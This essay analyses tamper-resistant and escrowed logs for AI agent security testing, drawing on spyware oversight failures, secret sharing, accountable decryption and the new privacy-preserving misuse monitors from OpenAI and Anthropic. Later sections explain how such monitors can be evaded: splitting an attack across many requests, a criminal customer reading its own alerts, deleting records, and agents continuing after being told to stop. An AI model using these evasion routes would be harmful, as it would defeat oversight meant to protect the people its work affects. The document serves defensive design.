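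Paragon could help prosecutors identify which customers to ask. However, Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that the company had not answered the requests Italian magistrates sent to Israel. Its 2025 offer to check the logs is hard to reconcile with its silence towards prosecutors a year later.

COPASIR kept looking into the affair, but apparently with a weaker method. Its *Relazione sull’attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) covers possible attacks on other journalists and on well-known figures in Italian finance. For these cases, the committee describes asking the government for information and being told that the services had acted lawfully. It doesn't describe any new searches of the logs. The committee approved the report in August 2026, but the section on Graphite doesn't mention the prosecutors' finding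 about Cancellato.

### Intellexa's access to its customers' systems

Intellexa apparently could see its customers' operations. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses leaked company files, including training videos. It concludes that Intellexa staff could remotely access Predator systems when the videos were made, even systems on government customers' own premises. Amnesty's statement on the “Intellexa Leaks” adds that this access seems to have included, "at least in some cases", logs showing details of operations and targets.

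Paolo Lezzi, who runs the competing spyware company Memento Labs, doubts this. He said no government agency would accept such access and that the video might show a demonstration system. His company connects to customers' systems only to fix technical problems, for a limited time and under the customer's supervision. All Global News' *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims* reports his comments and adds that Amnesty remains confident the system was live. Lezzi knows the business, but he has an interest in reassuring its customers. Amnesty's account is more convincing because it has examined the files.

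Intellexa's access doesn't seem to have protected the people its customers spied on. Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist whose phone was infected with Predator, waited almost five years for a ruling acknowledging what had happened to him. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including Dilian. Rijtano describes this as the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. Their sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance.

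A vendor that can read the logs loses a customer if it reports abuse, so it is a poor substitute for an independent overseer. If the vendor can also change files on the customer's server, the logs are less reliable as evidence, because the customer can blame the vendor for an incriminating entry. Graphite's register partly addresses this by recording the vendor's visits, provided that the vendor can't edit the register too.

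### Who can demand to see the record?

The cases mostly support the view that a record nobody can delete protects people only if someone independent can demand to see it. COPASIR's visits are a partial exception. The committee had a legal right to enter the agencies' offices, and the public learned from the committee that the state had monitored Casarini and Caccia. But it couldn't search other governments' logs, and it doesn't seem to have tested the logs it did see.

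An overseer also needs to know when to check the log. COPASIR knew to search for Cancellato's number because WhatsApp had warned him. It nevertheless recommended that Parliament consider having a public body check whether surveillance is lawful before messaging companies alert users. It reasonably wanted to avoid tipping off the targets of legitimate investigations. But if that body wrongly accepted an agency's assurances, the target might never hear of the surveillance, and then nobody would ask for the log.

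In 2023 the European Parliament recommended almost the opposite, that governments notify people they had monitored and give independent bodies the data needed to investigate abuse. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliamentary inquiry behind the recommendations, told Rijtano three years later that "nothing has been done". In Spain and Hungary, state secrecy still prevents victims from learning who spied on them and why.

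### How far the lesson applies to AI agents

A government officer chooses the target of Pegasus, Graphite or Predator, so a log entry with the officer's name and the target's number largely establishes who is responsible. A similar entry isn't enough for an AI agent, which may do things its operator never asked for.

The problem of who controls the log does apply to AI agent tools. A security tester who keeps the only transcript of a test holds the evidence against themselves, much as AISE and AISI do. So does a business that stores its own prompts for a model provider's automated checks. In both cases, a promise that the customer can't delete the log is much more useful if the contract also names an independent person who can open it without the customer's consent.

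Overseers of AI agents have some advantages, though. They can often compare the operator's log with the provider's, whereas NSO and Paragon say they cannot see their customers' operations. A private testing firm usually can't invoke state secrecy when a court asks for its logs. The client who hires the tester is usually also the target, so it can insist, before the test begins, on access to the log. Cancellato had no contract with whoever hacked his phone, and without WhatsApp's warning he might never have known to ask for a log.

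## Escrowed logs that open only under set conditions

An escrowed log is an encrypted record. Other people hold its key, whole or in parts, and release it only under set conditions. This could help in disputes like the one over Graphite, in which the Italian agencies refused an inspection that would have exposed confidential data. With such a log, an inspector could open a few relevant entries without the agencies' consent and without seeing the rest.

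### One log from start to finish

Suppose a security firm is about to use an agent to test a client's network. The firm and the client choose five people or organisations as trustees, who each hold one share of a private key. They agree that any three trustees can open the log together.

During the test, a logging program encrypts each entry with a fresh symmetric key, then encrypts that key with the trustees' public key. It stores both results in a hash chain and deletes the unencrypted text. The client can keep the file on its own servers because it can't read the entries.

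Two months later, customer records from server B turn up for sale. The client wants to know what the agent did there between 10:00 and 10:30 on the day of the test. It posts a request, with its reasons, to an append-only log that the tester can also read. The trustees check that the request is in the log and meets the agreed conditions. If three of them approve, they use their shares to recover only the keys to the entries from that half hour. The client decrypts the entries and checks them against the hash chain.

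The request stays in the append-only log, so the tester can see what the client opened and when. Selecting entries this way requires each one to have an unencrypted label with its time and server. Anyone who steals the file therefore learns which servers the agent visited, though not what it did there.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a very similar scheme called transparent decryption, in which trustees use their shares only once a request is in the log. The scheme depends on the trustees following that rule, because three dishonest trustees could combine their shares in private and leave no trace.

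### Splitting a key

Shamir secret sharing splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. The simplest version relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 42. The person splitting it picks a random number, here 7, and uses the line

f(x) = 42 + 7x (mod 97)

where "mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The three trustees receive f(1) = 49, f(2) = 56 and f(3) = 63. The remainder makes no difference to these shares, but if the random number had been 60, the first share would have been 102 − 97 = 5.

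Any two trustees can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. Trustees 1 and 2 see the line rise by 7 in one step, so they subtract 7 from 49 and get 42. Trustees 2 and 3 find the same slope and subtract two steps, or 14, from 56. Trustees 1 and 3 see a rise of 14 over two steps, which is also a slope of 7.

Without another share, trustee 1 knows only that the line passes through 49 at x = 1. If the secret were 10, the slope would be 39, and if it were 48, the slope would be 1. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so a single share doesn't rule out any of them. To require three trustees instead of two, the person splitting the secret adds a random multiple of x², which makes the line a curve that takes three points to determine.

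Simply splitting a log's decryption key among trustees has a weakness, because whoever splits or reassembles the key knows all of it and could read every entry. Better systems never assemble the key. Each trustee generates their own secret, the trustees combine only the public halves, and each later applies their share to the particular entry that needs decrypting.

Generating keys for a group of trustees is easy to get wrong. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, studies the trustees who hold the keys to electronic elections and finds that one of the few published methods for generating such keys is insecure. If most of the trustees are dishonest, one of them can wait for the others' public keys, choose a public key that cancels them out, and learn the whole private key. The usual remedy is to make each trustee prove that they know the secret behind their own public key.

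### How likely is a wrongful opening?

Suppose that each of five trustees has a 5% chance of being compromised while the log exists, independently of the others. Someone can open the log wrongfully if at least three are compromised:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder.

Trustees can also lose their keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its own election because one of its three trustees had lost their share of the decryption key (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude. For the rerun it required only two. The journalist Turner reports that it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

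If each share also has a 5% chance of being lost, the options compare as follows:

| Shares needed | Chance of wrongful opening | Chance that nobody can open the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The figures that make three of five look like a good compromise assume that trustees fail independently, which is doubtful. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees typically use identical software and press the buttons they are told to press. A flaw in that software could expose every share at once. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the chance of a wrongful opening under the 3-of-5 scheme nearly tenfold, to about 1.1%, and adding more trustees who use the same software would hardly help. A convincing forged court order might also fool all five.

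Ideally, trustees would choose their own devices and software. Benaloh and colleagues think this is unlikely to become common in elections and suggest relying partly on secure hardware that can prove what software it runs.

### Making openings accountable

As a teenager, the computer scientist Mark Ryan didn't want to tell his parents where he was going in the evening. They agreed that he would leave the details in a sealed envelope. If he didn't come home, his parents could open it and help the police look for him. If he came home, he could check that it was still sealed.

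Someone with the key to an encrypted file can read a copy without leaving a trace. To prevent this, Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017) proposes keeping the key inside a hardware device that never releases it. The device decrypts only when it receives proof that the request is in an append-only log and that nobody has removed anything from the log since the device last checked it.

The keeper of the log could still cheat by showing one version to the device and another to the users. To prevent this, the device signs its latest fingerprint of the log together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. Users can then check that the device is following the same log as they are. Ryan says users who are denied access to the log or the device should assume that the agreement has broken down.

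Ryan's scheme guarantees only that users can detect decryptions. Other rules must set who may request a decryption and on what grounds. The whole scheme also depends on the device, which he suggests an international coalition of companies could build.

Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a full system using trusted hardware. With 300,000 log entries, a decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and identifying a dishonest decryptor took at most 69 milliseconds. However, they promise detection only with "non-negligible probability", a technical term for a chance that isn't vanishingly small.

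*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents AUDIT, a system for American courts that deals with requests for data rather than the keys. Judges often order technology companies to hand over a user's data and seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out, but some forget to unseal it. With AUDIT, the judge posts the seal's expiry date to a public ledger, along with a commitment, which is a string that hides the order's content but prevents the judge from substituting a different order later.

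The police then post a commitment to their request, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which proves that the request matches a judge's order without revealing anything else about either. The company does the same for the data it hands over. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under AUDIT, the prosecutor's requests would have had no judge's commitment to match.

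The courts can also publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge splits their figures into 12 shares, one for each regional appeals court, and the appeals courts calculate the total together. The figures stay private if at least one of these courts is uncompromised. In a simulation, the calculation took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges.

AUDIT assumes that the courts follow the protocol. It also can't detect when a police force and a company agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues leave that problem to the judge who later hears the evidence.

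Commitments would be useful for agent logs too. A client who suspects a tester of theft may not want to warn them with a public request. The client could instead post a commitment to the request, along with the date it will reveal the request.

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer aimed to make the encryption itself enforce the rules on police access to messages, even if officials are corrupt or someone has stolen the key. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the master key should be unusable if a warrant breaks the published policy or there is no audit trail.

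Green and colleagues found a way to let police read only the messages covered by a warrant, but it works only for future messages. The police first publish information about the warrant, and users' software takes it into account when encrypting. Past messages are much harder, because the sender has to encrypt them before anyone knows which ones a warrant will cover. Green and colleagues proved that any system meeting their definition for past messages would yield extractable witness encryption, a powerful form of encryption that is unlikely to exist in its general form. They stress that they aren't proposing either system for real use.

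| Proposal | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | Users can detect decryptions | The hardware is sound, and users can see the log |
| AUDIT | The public can check that requests match judges' orders | Courts follow the protocol, and police and companies don't collude |
| Green and colleagues, future messages | Police can read only what a published warrant already covers | Users' software receives updates about warrants |
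| Green and colleagues, past messages | Police can read older messages only after publishing information about a warrant | A form of encryption that may not exist |

When an agent logs an entry about server B at 10:05, nobody knows that the entry will matter two months later. The strongest guarantee is therefore unavailable for now, and an escrowed log has to rely on trustees, hardware or both. The client can get part of that guarantee by naming in advance the entries it wants to read, such as any that involve a server outside the agreed scope.

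### The case against key escrow

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and send an encrypted copy of each call's key along with the call. Two escrow agencies would each hold one share of the chip's own key, and investigators would need both shares to decrypt a call. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that only AT&T made a full product with the chip, a device that cost over $1,000, and that the government promised to buy a significant number of them. Blaze, who worked for AT&T at the time, discovered that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the encrypted copy of the call's key useless. The government later abandoned the chip.

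Officials in the US and Britain revived the idea in the 2010s. Fifteen experts, including Blaze and Green, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that keys that open everyone's data would attract the best attackers. They also expected the added complexity to create security flaws, since hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the new features.

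The report gives examples of lawful access that went wrong. In 2004 and 2005, someone used a wiretapping feature in a Vodafone telephone switch to listen in on 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders seem to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over ten years.

Abelson and colleagues describe the Clipper proposal as narrower and better defined than what officials wanted in 2015. If the US and Britain got access to encrypted data, other countries would ask for it too, and someone would have to decide which of them respected the rule of law enough to have it.

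### Do these objections apply to one tool's log?

Complexity is much less of a problem for a log with one format, one piece of software and a few trustees whom the parties chose. Abelson and colleagues note that many companies already escrow the keys to encrypted devices, but they think extending this to the whole world is difficult.

Speed also matters less here. They argued that splitting keys or storing them offline would be impractical because police want rapid access. An inquiry into a finished test can usually wait a few days. An ordinary log is still necessary for the contact who has to tell a test from a live intrusion, because that decision is urgent.

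A government mandate would cover everyone who sends private messages, with or without their consent, whereas a tester and a client can agree to escrow in their contract. But the client's customers, whose data may also be in the log, haven't agreed to it.

Putting so many secrets in one place is still a serious risk. *Soei* (2026) examines five months of one developer's work with AI agents and finds strings that look like passwords or access tokens in 16 of 45 sessions. The agents repeated secrets in their messages and passed them into commands. If a popular testing tool used the same five trustees for all its customers, a thief with three shares and the encrypted files could read about the weaknesses of thousands of networks.

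Removing secrets before encryption would help. The filtered log in *Soei* contains no matches, although this check, like Belt's, could miss whatever the filter missed. New keys for each test would also prevent one theft from exposing every client.

The trustees can limit the danger further by destroying their shares on an agreed date. If three of the five do so, the other two can't open the logs. But nobody can prove that a trustee kept no copy.

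Foreign governments are a smaller threat here than they are with private messages, because they would gain access to much less, and a government that can compel the trustees may also be able to compel the tester or the client. But each trustee is one more person a court can order to cooperate, perhaps in secret. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which analyses a Chinese scheme for escrowing the identities of the people behind AI agents, concludes that nobody should deploy escrow where courts can't be shown to restrain the authority that holds the keys. It also argues that a country should apply its own legal process before honouring another country's requests.

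Escrow seems to weaken only slightly the objection that demands for access will grow. Once trustees can open a log to settle a dispute about scope, insurers and police forces will want to use it for other purposes. A contract can forbid this, but a court may not feel bound by it.

### Junk entries and tools without escrow

Escrow can't ensure that an entry contains anything useful. Green and colleagues warn that users could encrypt a message themselves before the escrow system does, so police who open it would find nothing readable. A dishonest tester could likewise fill entries with junk, and nobody would notice until there was a dispute.

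Trustees could check for junk entries by opening a random sample of the log after every test. If 5% of the entries are junk, a sample of 50 will include at least one about 92% of the time. If only one entry in 1,000 is junk, a sample of that size will include one only about 5% of the time. The check would not catch entries that are readable but false.

A record is safer if someone other than the tester writes it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) presents Sello, a system in which online services issue signed receipts for the actions an agent takes on them. The services encrypt the receipts for the agent's owner and post them to public logs, so a dishonest operator can't alter them afterwards. The system requires at least one of the services to be honest.

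Sello currently leaves out key escrow, so an owner under suspicion could refuse to decrypt the receipts or claim to have lost the key. Escrowing the key with trustees could solve that problem. But Sello is better suited to an agent that books flights than to one that attacks a network, because the target of a hidden test wouldn't issue receipts to an intruder it hasn't noticed.

Critics of the Clipper chip asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could open. Escrowed logs face the same objection, since criminals can choose another tool or, as with any log in open-source software, edit the code to disable logging. Escrow would therefore be useful mainly between people who already have a contract.

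### Proposals for AI agents

As of December 2026, no deployed system seems to escrow the logs of AI agents. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, comes closest. It breaks a model's reasoning into steps and encrypts each step with its own key. An auditor receives the keys for one step and the steps immediately before it, so no single auditor can read all the reasoning. A set number of participants must cooperate to release the keys, and a blockchain records which auditor checked each part and what they concluded.

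*TRUST* proposes something close to an escrowed log, but for a different purpose. Its design allows routine audits without revealing a company's reasoning methods to competitors, whereas an escrowed log stays closed unless something goes wrong. Much of the same technology could probably serve both purposes.

Other researchers want investigators to see more than the public does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period, use redacted versions in incident reports, and be ready to give investigators fuller ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that redaction can make it harder to find the cause of a fault, and suggests a secure audit mode with strict controls. If the developer holds the full log, an investigator still depends on the developer to hand it over, which using trustees would avoid.

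*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that attackers could reveal confidential information by exploiting agents that file or analyse incident reports. An AI agent that reviewed requests to open escrowed logs for a busy trustee would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### Who could serve as a trustee?

For a security firm, the tester and the client could hold one share each, and a law firm, an insurer and a professional body could hold the other three. Neither the tester nor the client could stop the log from being opened, and the two together couldn't open it without one of the other three. The insurer isn't neutral, because it might have to pay for a failed test, but it has a good reason to keep its share safe.

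A rival security firm would understand the requests better than a lawyer would, but as a trustee it would also want to read about its competitor's clients. The system can reduce this risk by sending each trustee's contribution directly to the person who made the request, so trustees can approve an opening without seeing the entries. The outside trustees should also use different software and answer to different people, or the calculated risk of 0.12% won't be reliable.

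A newsroom's choice is harder because its log may name a source, and the people most eager to see it may be in government. It could choose a press-freedom group, a retired judge and news organisations in several countries, so that no single government could easily compel three of them. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that people whose main threat is the state should keep control themselves. By that reasoning, a newsroom that investigates its own government should keep its keys and escrow at most a record of what its agent did, with names and documents removed before encryption.

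## Automated misuse checks on records the provider's staff cannot read

Trustees can open a log months after a test, but a model provider wants to notice an attack while it is happening. In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both systems, software searches a business customer's records for misuse without showing the text to the provider's staff.

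OpenAI and Anthropic want to catch misuse that is visible only across many requests, but they have customers who won't let a provider keep their text. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes a consultant who says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day rule. But software can't detect a pattern over time unless it stores some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Each system therefore still needs a log, and the systems differ mainly in who holds it and who is notified of an alarm.

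### Private Safety Processing

Suppose a security firm with zero data retention (ZDR) uses an OpenAI model to test a client's network. Its agent sends a request containing the names of the client's servers. The model answers, and a classifier automatically checks the exchange, as it would under ordinary ZDR.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's account of OpenAI's published terms and setup guide, describes the next step. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the firm's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the firm turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

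Software then looks for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions both misuse by people and agents that misbehave on their own, for instance by continuing after someone has told them to stop.

If the software finds something, the firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the text unless the firm chooses to share it. The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies here too. The system is for eligible business and API customers. It doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

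A lot depends on the first classifier, because if it judges an exchange harmless, the system stores that exchange only if the sampling policy picks it. Suppose an attacker spreads a job over 20 requests, and the software needs at least two of them to detect a connection. If the classifier refers none of them and the policy samples 1% of traffic, the system has about a 1.7% chance of storing two or more. If the classifier refers each request with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance is over 99%. A more sensitive classifier would catch more attackers, but the system would also store more of what honest customers write.

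### Private Retention

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the encrypted records on its own infrastructure instead of the customer's. OpenAI says it may also impose this arrangement by making a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs, which it excludes from human review "unless required by applicable law".

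OpenAI's terms limit Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content, to severe risks, but set no such limit on Private Retention. That is defensible, since Private Retention exposes less to OpenAI's staff. But a customer that chose ZDR to keep its data off OpenAI's servers could lose that protection without being suspected of anything.

It is also less clear who holds the keys. In August OpenAI was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Its terms for Private Retention mention encryption but don't name the keyholder, and they refer readers to an appendix of a technical white paper. OpenAI lets customers use their own keys for other stored data, but it describes that service as covering application state, such as saved conversations, and not the abuse monitoring logs.

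The legal exception suggests that OpenAI may be able to decrypt the records. If only the customer had the key, OpenAI couldn't show the text to a reviewer, whatever the law required. A customer that receives a notice should ask who can decrypt the records before it sends anything confidential.

Private Retention also covers only three of the API's interfaces, including the two main ones for text, whereas ZDR covers those plus image generation, speech and several others. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, not necessarily everything a customer sends.

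### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the security firm uses Fable 5.2 with all of Anthropic's new options turned on, the records go to the firm's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the firm's encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the firm's credentials. It sends any flags to the firm, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

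The firm must opt in separately to each of keeping the data in its own storage, managing the keys and having only automated review. If it keeps the data in its own storage but doesn't opt in to automated-only review, Anthropic's approved reviewers can presumably still open a flagged conversation. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the firm pays its cloud company for storage and for reading and moving the data.

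Large banks had considerable influence on the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial security group worked out what a bank would need, including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers in all. Their input helps explain why the human reviewer works for the customer.

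Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go to the customer but doesn't mention whether Anthropic gets a copy. Under its ordinary ZDR terms, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it probably learns at least that some requests looked suspicious.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, if it opts in |
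| Who holds the keys | OpenAI's key is not enough if the customer adds its own | Not specified in OpenAI's terms | Customer, if it opts in |
| Who receives alerts | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Presumably the same | Customer |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity | Presumably the same, and the text if the law requires human review | Not specified, probably classifier results |
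| What is optional | Customer-managed keys, and the whole system except for ZDR projects that use GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI can impose it | Storage, keys and automated-only review, each separately |
| Status in December 2026 | Phased release to API customers since 22 September | Part of OpenAI's published terms | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

In August, a week before Anthropic announced its system, Gogia described how the two companies disagreed. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. According to the announcement, Anthropic now offers to leave both the case and the alert with the customer. Not every customer can have this yet, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access.

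### Can hardware keep the staff out?

Encryption protects a stored record, but the software has to decrypt the record to check it. At that moment, anyone who controls the computer could normally read it too. OpenAI promises in its announcement that staff won't have access, but doesn't explain what stops them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technologies that could prevent such access, including confidential computing and remote attestation.

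Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of a computer called a trusted execution environment. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts the program's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. This should protect the data even if someone has taken over the computer's operating system.

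Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in that environment. For a misuse check, the processor could calculate a fingerprint of the checking program and sign it with a key built into the hardware. The customer's key service would verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version. If they matched, it would release the decryption key to the isolated program, which would decrypt the records, look for misuse and send out only an alert. If a technician had secretly added a line to copy the text elsewhere, the fingerprint would be different and the program would not get the decryption key.

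Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same sequence for the AI model itself, which the isolated environment can decrypt only after attestation succeeds. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* relies on attestation to show that only the correct code handles users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have also studied how to run a language model with confidential computing, but Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't mention it. Customers of either company should therefore ask for attestation evidence rather than assume it exists.

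Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program does only what the provider promised. Suppose a provider added a classifier that raised a low-severity alert whenever a customer discussed a merger. The alert would contain no text and the program's fingerprint would be correct, but the provider would still learn a valuable secret. The customer could rule this out by reading the program's code, but publishing the code would let attackers practise against the classifiers until nothing triggered an alert. An independent auditor could instead inspect the code in private and publish the fingerprint of the version it approved.

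Updates make this harder because every change to the program changes its fingerprint, so someone has to approve the new version before it can read anything. If approval takes two weeks, the old version will miss any new trick during that time. If the provider can approve its own updates, the customer has to trust the provider again. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges, along with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents.

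*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that these clouds don't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a system that others could deploy, criticises Apple's and Google's private AI services for depending on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems, and finds design flaws in both. Customers can't easily check a system if only its maker can inspect the parts.

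A provider can also limit what leaves the isolated environment. Tinfoil, a small company that runs AI models in such environments, lets out one bit per conversation in its chat service, according to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*. The bit flags a violation and comes with the conversation's ID, but the category of the violation stays inside. If a provider used 16 categories and four levels of severity, there would be 64 possible alerts, so each could carry up to six bits. That is still very little data, but the provider might learn something about a small drug company's research from an alert marked "biological, high". A provider that receives only one bit, however, can't tell a suspected attack on a hospital from a much less serious breach of its rules.

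### Stolen credentials, a rogue employee and a dishonest customer

Both systems should help if a thief uses an honest company's access key at three in the morning to attack other firms. The company would get an alert, check the records in its own storage, see that none of its staff could have written the prompts, and cancel the key. The provider couldn't do this as confidently, because it doesn't know which of the company's staff work at night. Anthropic says its software looks for stolen credentials, while OpenAI's announcement mentions coordinated accounts but not stolen ones.

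The company has to read the alert in time. The intruder who gained an administrator's keys to an AWS account in eight minutes would probably have finished before the morning shift arrived. OpenAI has an advantage because it receives the category and severity itself and could suspend the account at once. Anthropic could also act on its own classifiers, but according to its announcement, the customer's staff are responsible for responding to a flag.

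A thief with wide access to the company's cloud account might find the stored records there and could then read other employees' prompts, delete records of the thief's own prompts, or turn off the alerts. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account and sending alerts to people outside the account under attack. It would also help if the provider could compare alerts across customers, since a thief with keys from five companies might do only a fifth of the work through each.

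The second case is an employee of a security firm who uses the firm's account to break into a former employer's server. The firm's ordinary work looks like an attack, so a provider would struggle to pick out the unauthorised break-in. Customer review is better than provider review here because the firm has the rules of engagement, which show which targets are authorised. The firm can compare them with the target in the record and find that no client owns the server. It can also ask the employee's manager.

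Alerts fail if the employee misusing the tool is the person who receives them. Large banks have separate teams to handle alerts, and Anthropic says businesses have long monitored for insider risk. A firm of four people might have one administrator who runs the tests, manages the storage and reads the alerts. Such a firm should send a copy of each alert to someone else, perhaps an outside accountant or a client. A software company that builds a product on a provider's model has a similar problem if one of its own users is an attacker. However, it will usually have less reason to protect that user than a firm has to protect its administrator.

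In the third case, the customer is itself the attacker, such as a criminal group that has set up a consultancy to get access. The alert then goes to the group, which learns which of its requests looked suspicious and can change its methods. Nobody at the consultancy will investigate. NSO has the same difficulty because it depends on its customers for evidence of their own abuse.

OpenAI's system keeps some protection in this case because OpenAI also gets a signal and decides on enforcement. Repeated high-severity alerts about attacks would be a good reason to suspend a new consultancy, even if OpenAI's staff couldn't read the records. OpenAI could also respond less drastically. It says it trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI doesn't say that alerts from Private Safety Processing trigger these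 wider refusals, but that would be a sensible use for them.

If OpenAI wants to see the text, it can switch the customer to Safety Retention, but only after giving written notice, which would warn an attacker. The earlier records would remain in the attacker's storage. OpenAI would know the type and severity of what had happened, but it couldn't identify or warn the victims.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores every flag. Only eligible customers get the system, which should keep out most crude front companies, but a patient criminal can register a real company or buy one. Anthropic's filters still block some dangerous requests as they arrive, but they check requests only one at a time. Sending Anthropic a copy of each serious flag, with only its category and severity, would close much of this gap without giving its staff any text.

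### False alarms and appeals

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose customers run a million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. If the software catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest sessions, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Either company's actual figures may differ, but any detector of rare events has the same problem.

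A person who can read the text can clear many false alarms quickly. Anthropic agrees that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and dismissing mistakes, and it gives that job to the customer. Gogia says OpenAI's design has moved the burden of investigation rather than removed it. A bank can handle the extra work, but a small testing firm's normal business may set off alarms every day.

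OpenAI's system might suspend an honest customer based only on a category and a severity. The customer can appeal by sharing relevant information with OpenAI. For the security firm, that information may be a transcript describing its client's weaknesses, which the firm chose ZDR to protect and may have promised not to disclose. The firm would have to share the transcript or accept the suspension, unless the rules of engagement or a short statement from the client satisfied OpenAI.

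An appeal also needs evidence, and OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts with information in their own systems. The firm should therefore keep its agent's local transcripts for at least the 30 days that OpenAI keeps its records. A firm that turned off its transcripts for privacy might struggle to defend itself, particularly if it couldn't decrypt the safety records without OpenAI's help.

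Anthropic's customers review flags themselves, so a false alarm needn't lead to a dispute with Anthropic. If Anthropic suspended an account anyway, the customer would face the same choice about what to disclose. The announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't describe a separate procedure for appealing a suspension.

### When the customer deletes the records

According to Convective, OpenAI requires customers to set up their storage so that it doesn't delete safety records before the 30 days are over. But the customer controls the storage account, so an attacker could ignore this rule, delete the records by hand, or make them unreadable by destroying its own encryption key.

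OpenAI should at least be able to notice when a record is missing, because the index would still point to it. Whether it could detect an altered record depends on what the index contains. If OpenAI stored a fingerprint of each encrypted record, it could detect any change, as with a sealed log that has an outside witness. However, neither the index nor a fingerprint can recover the original text.

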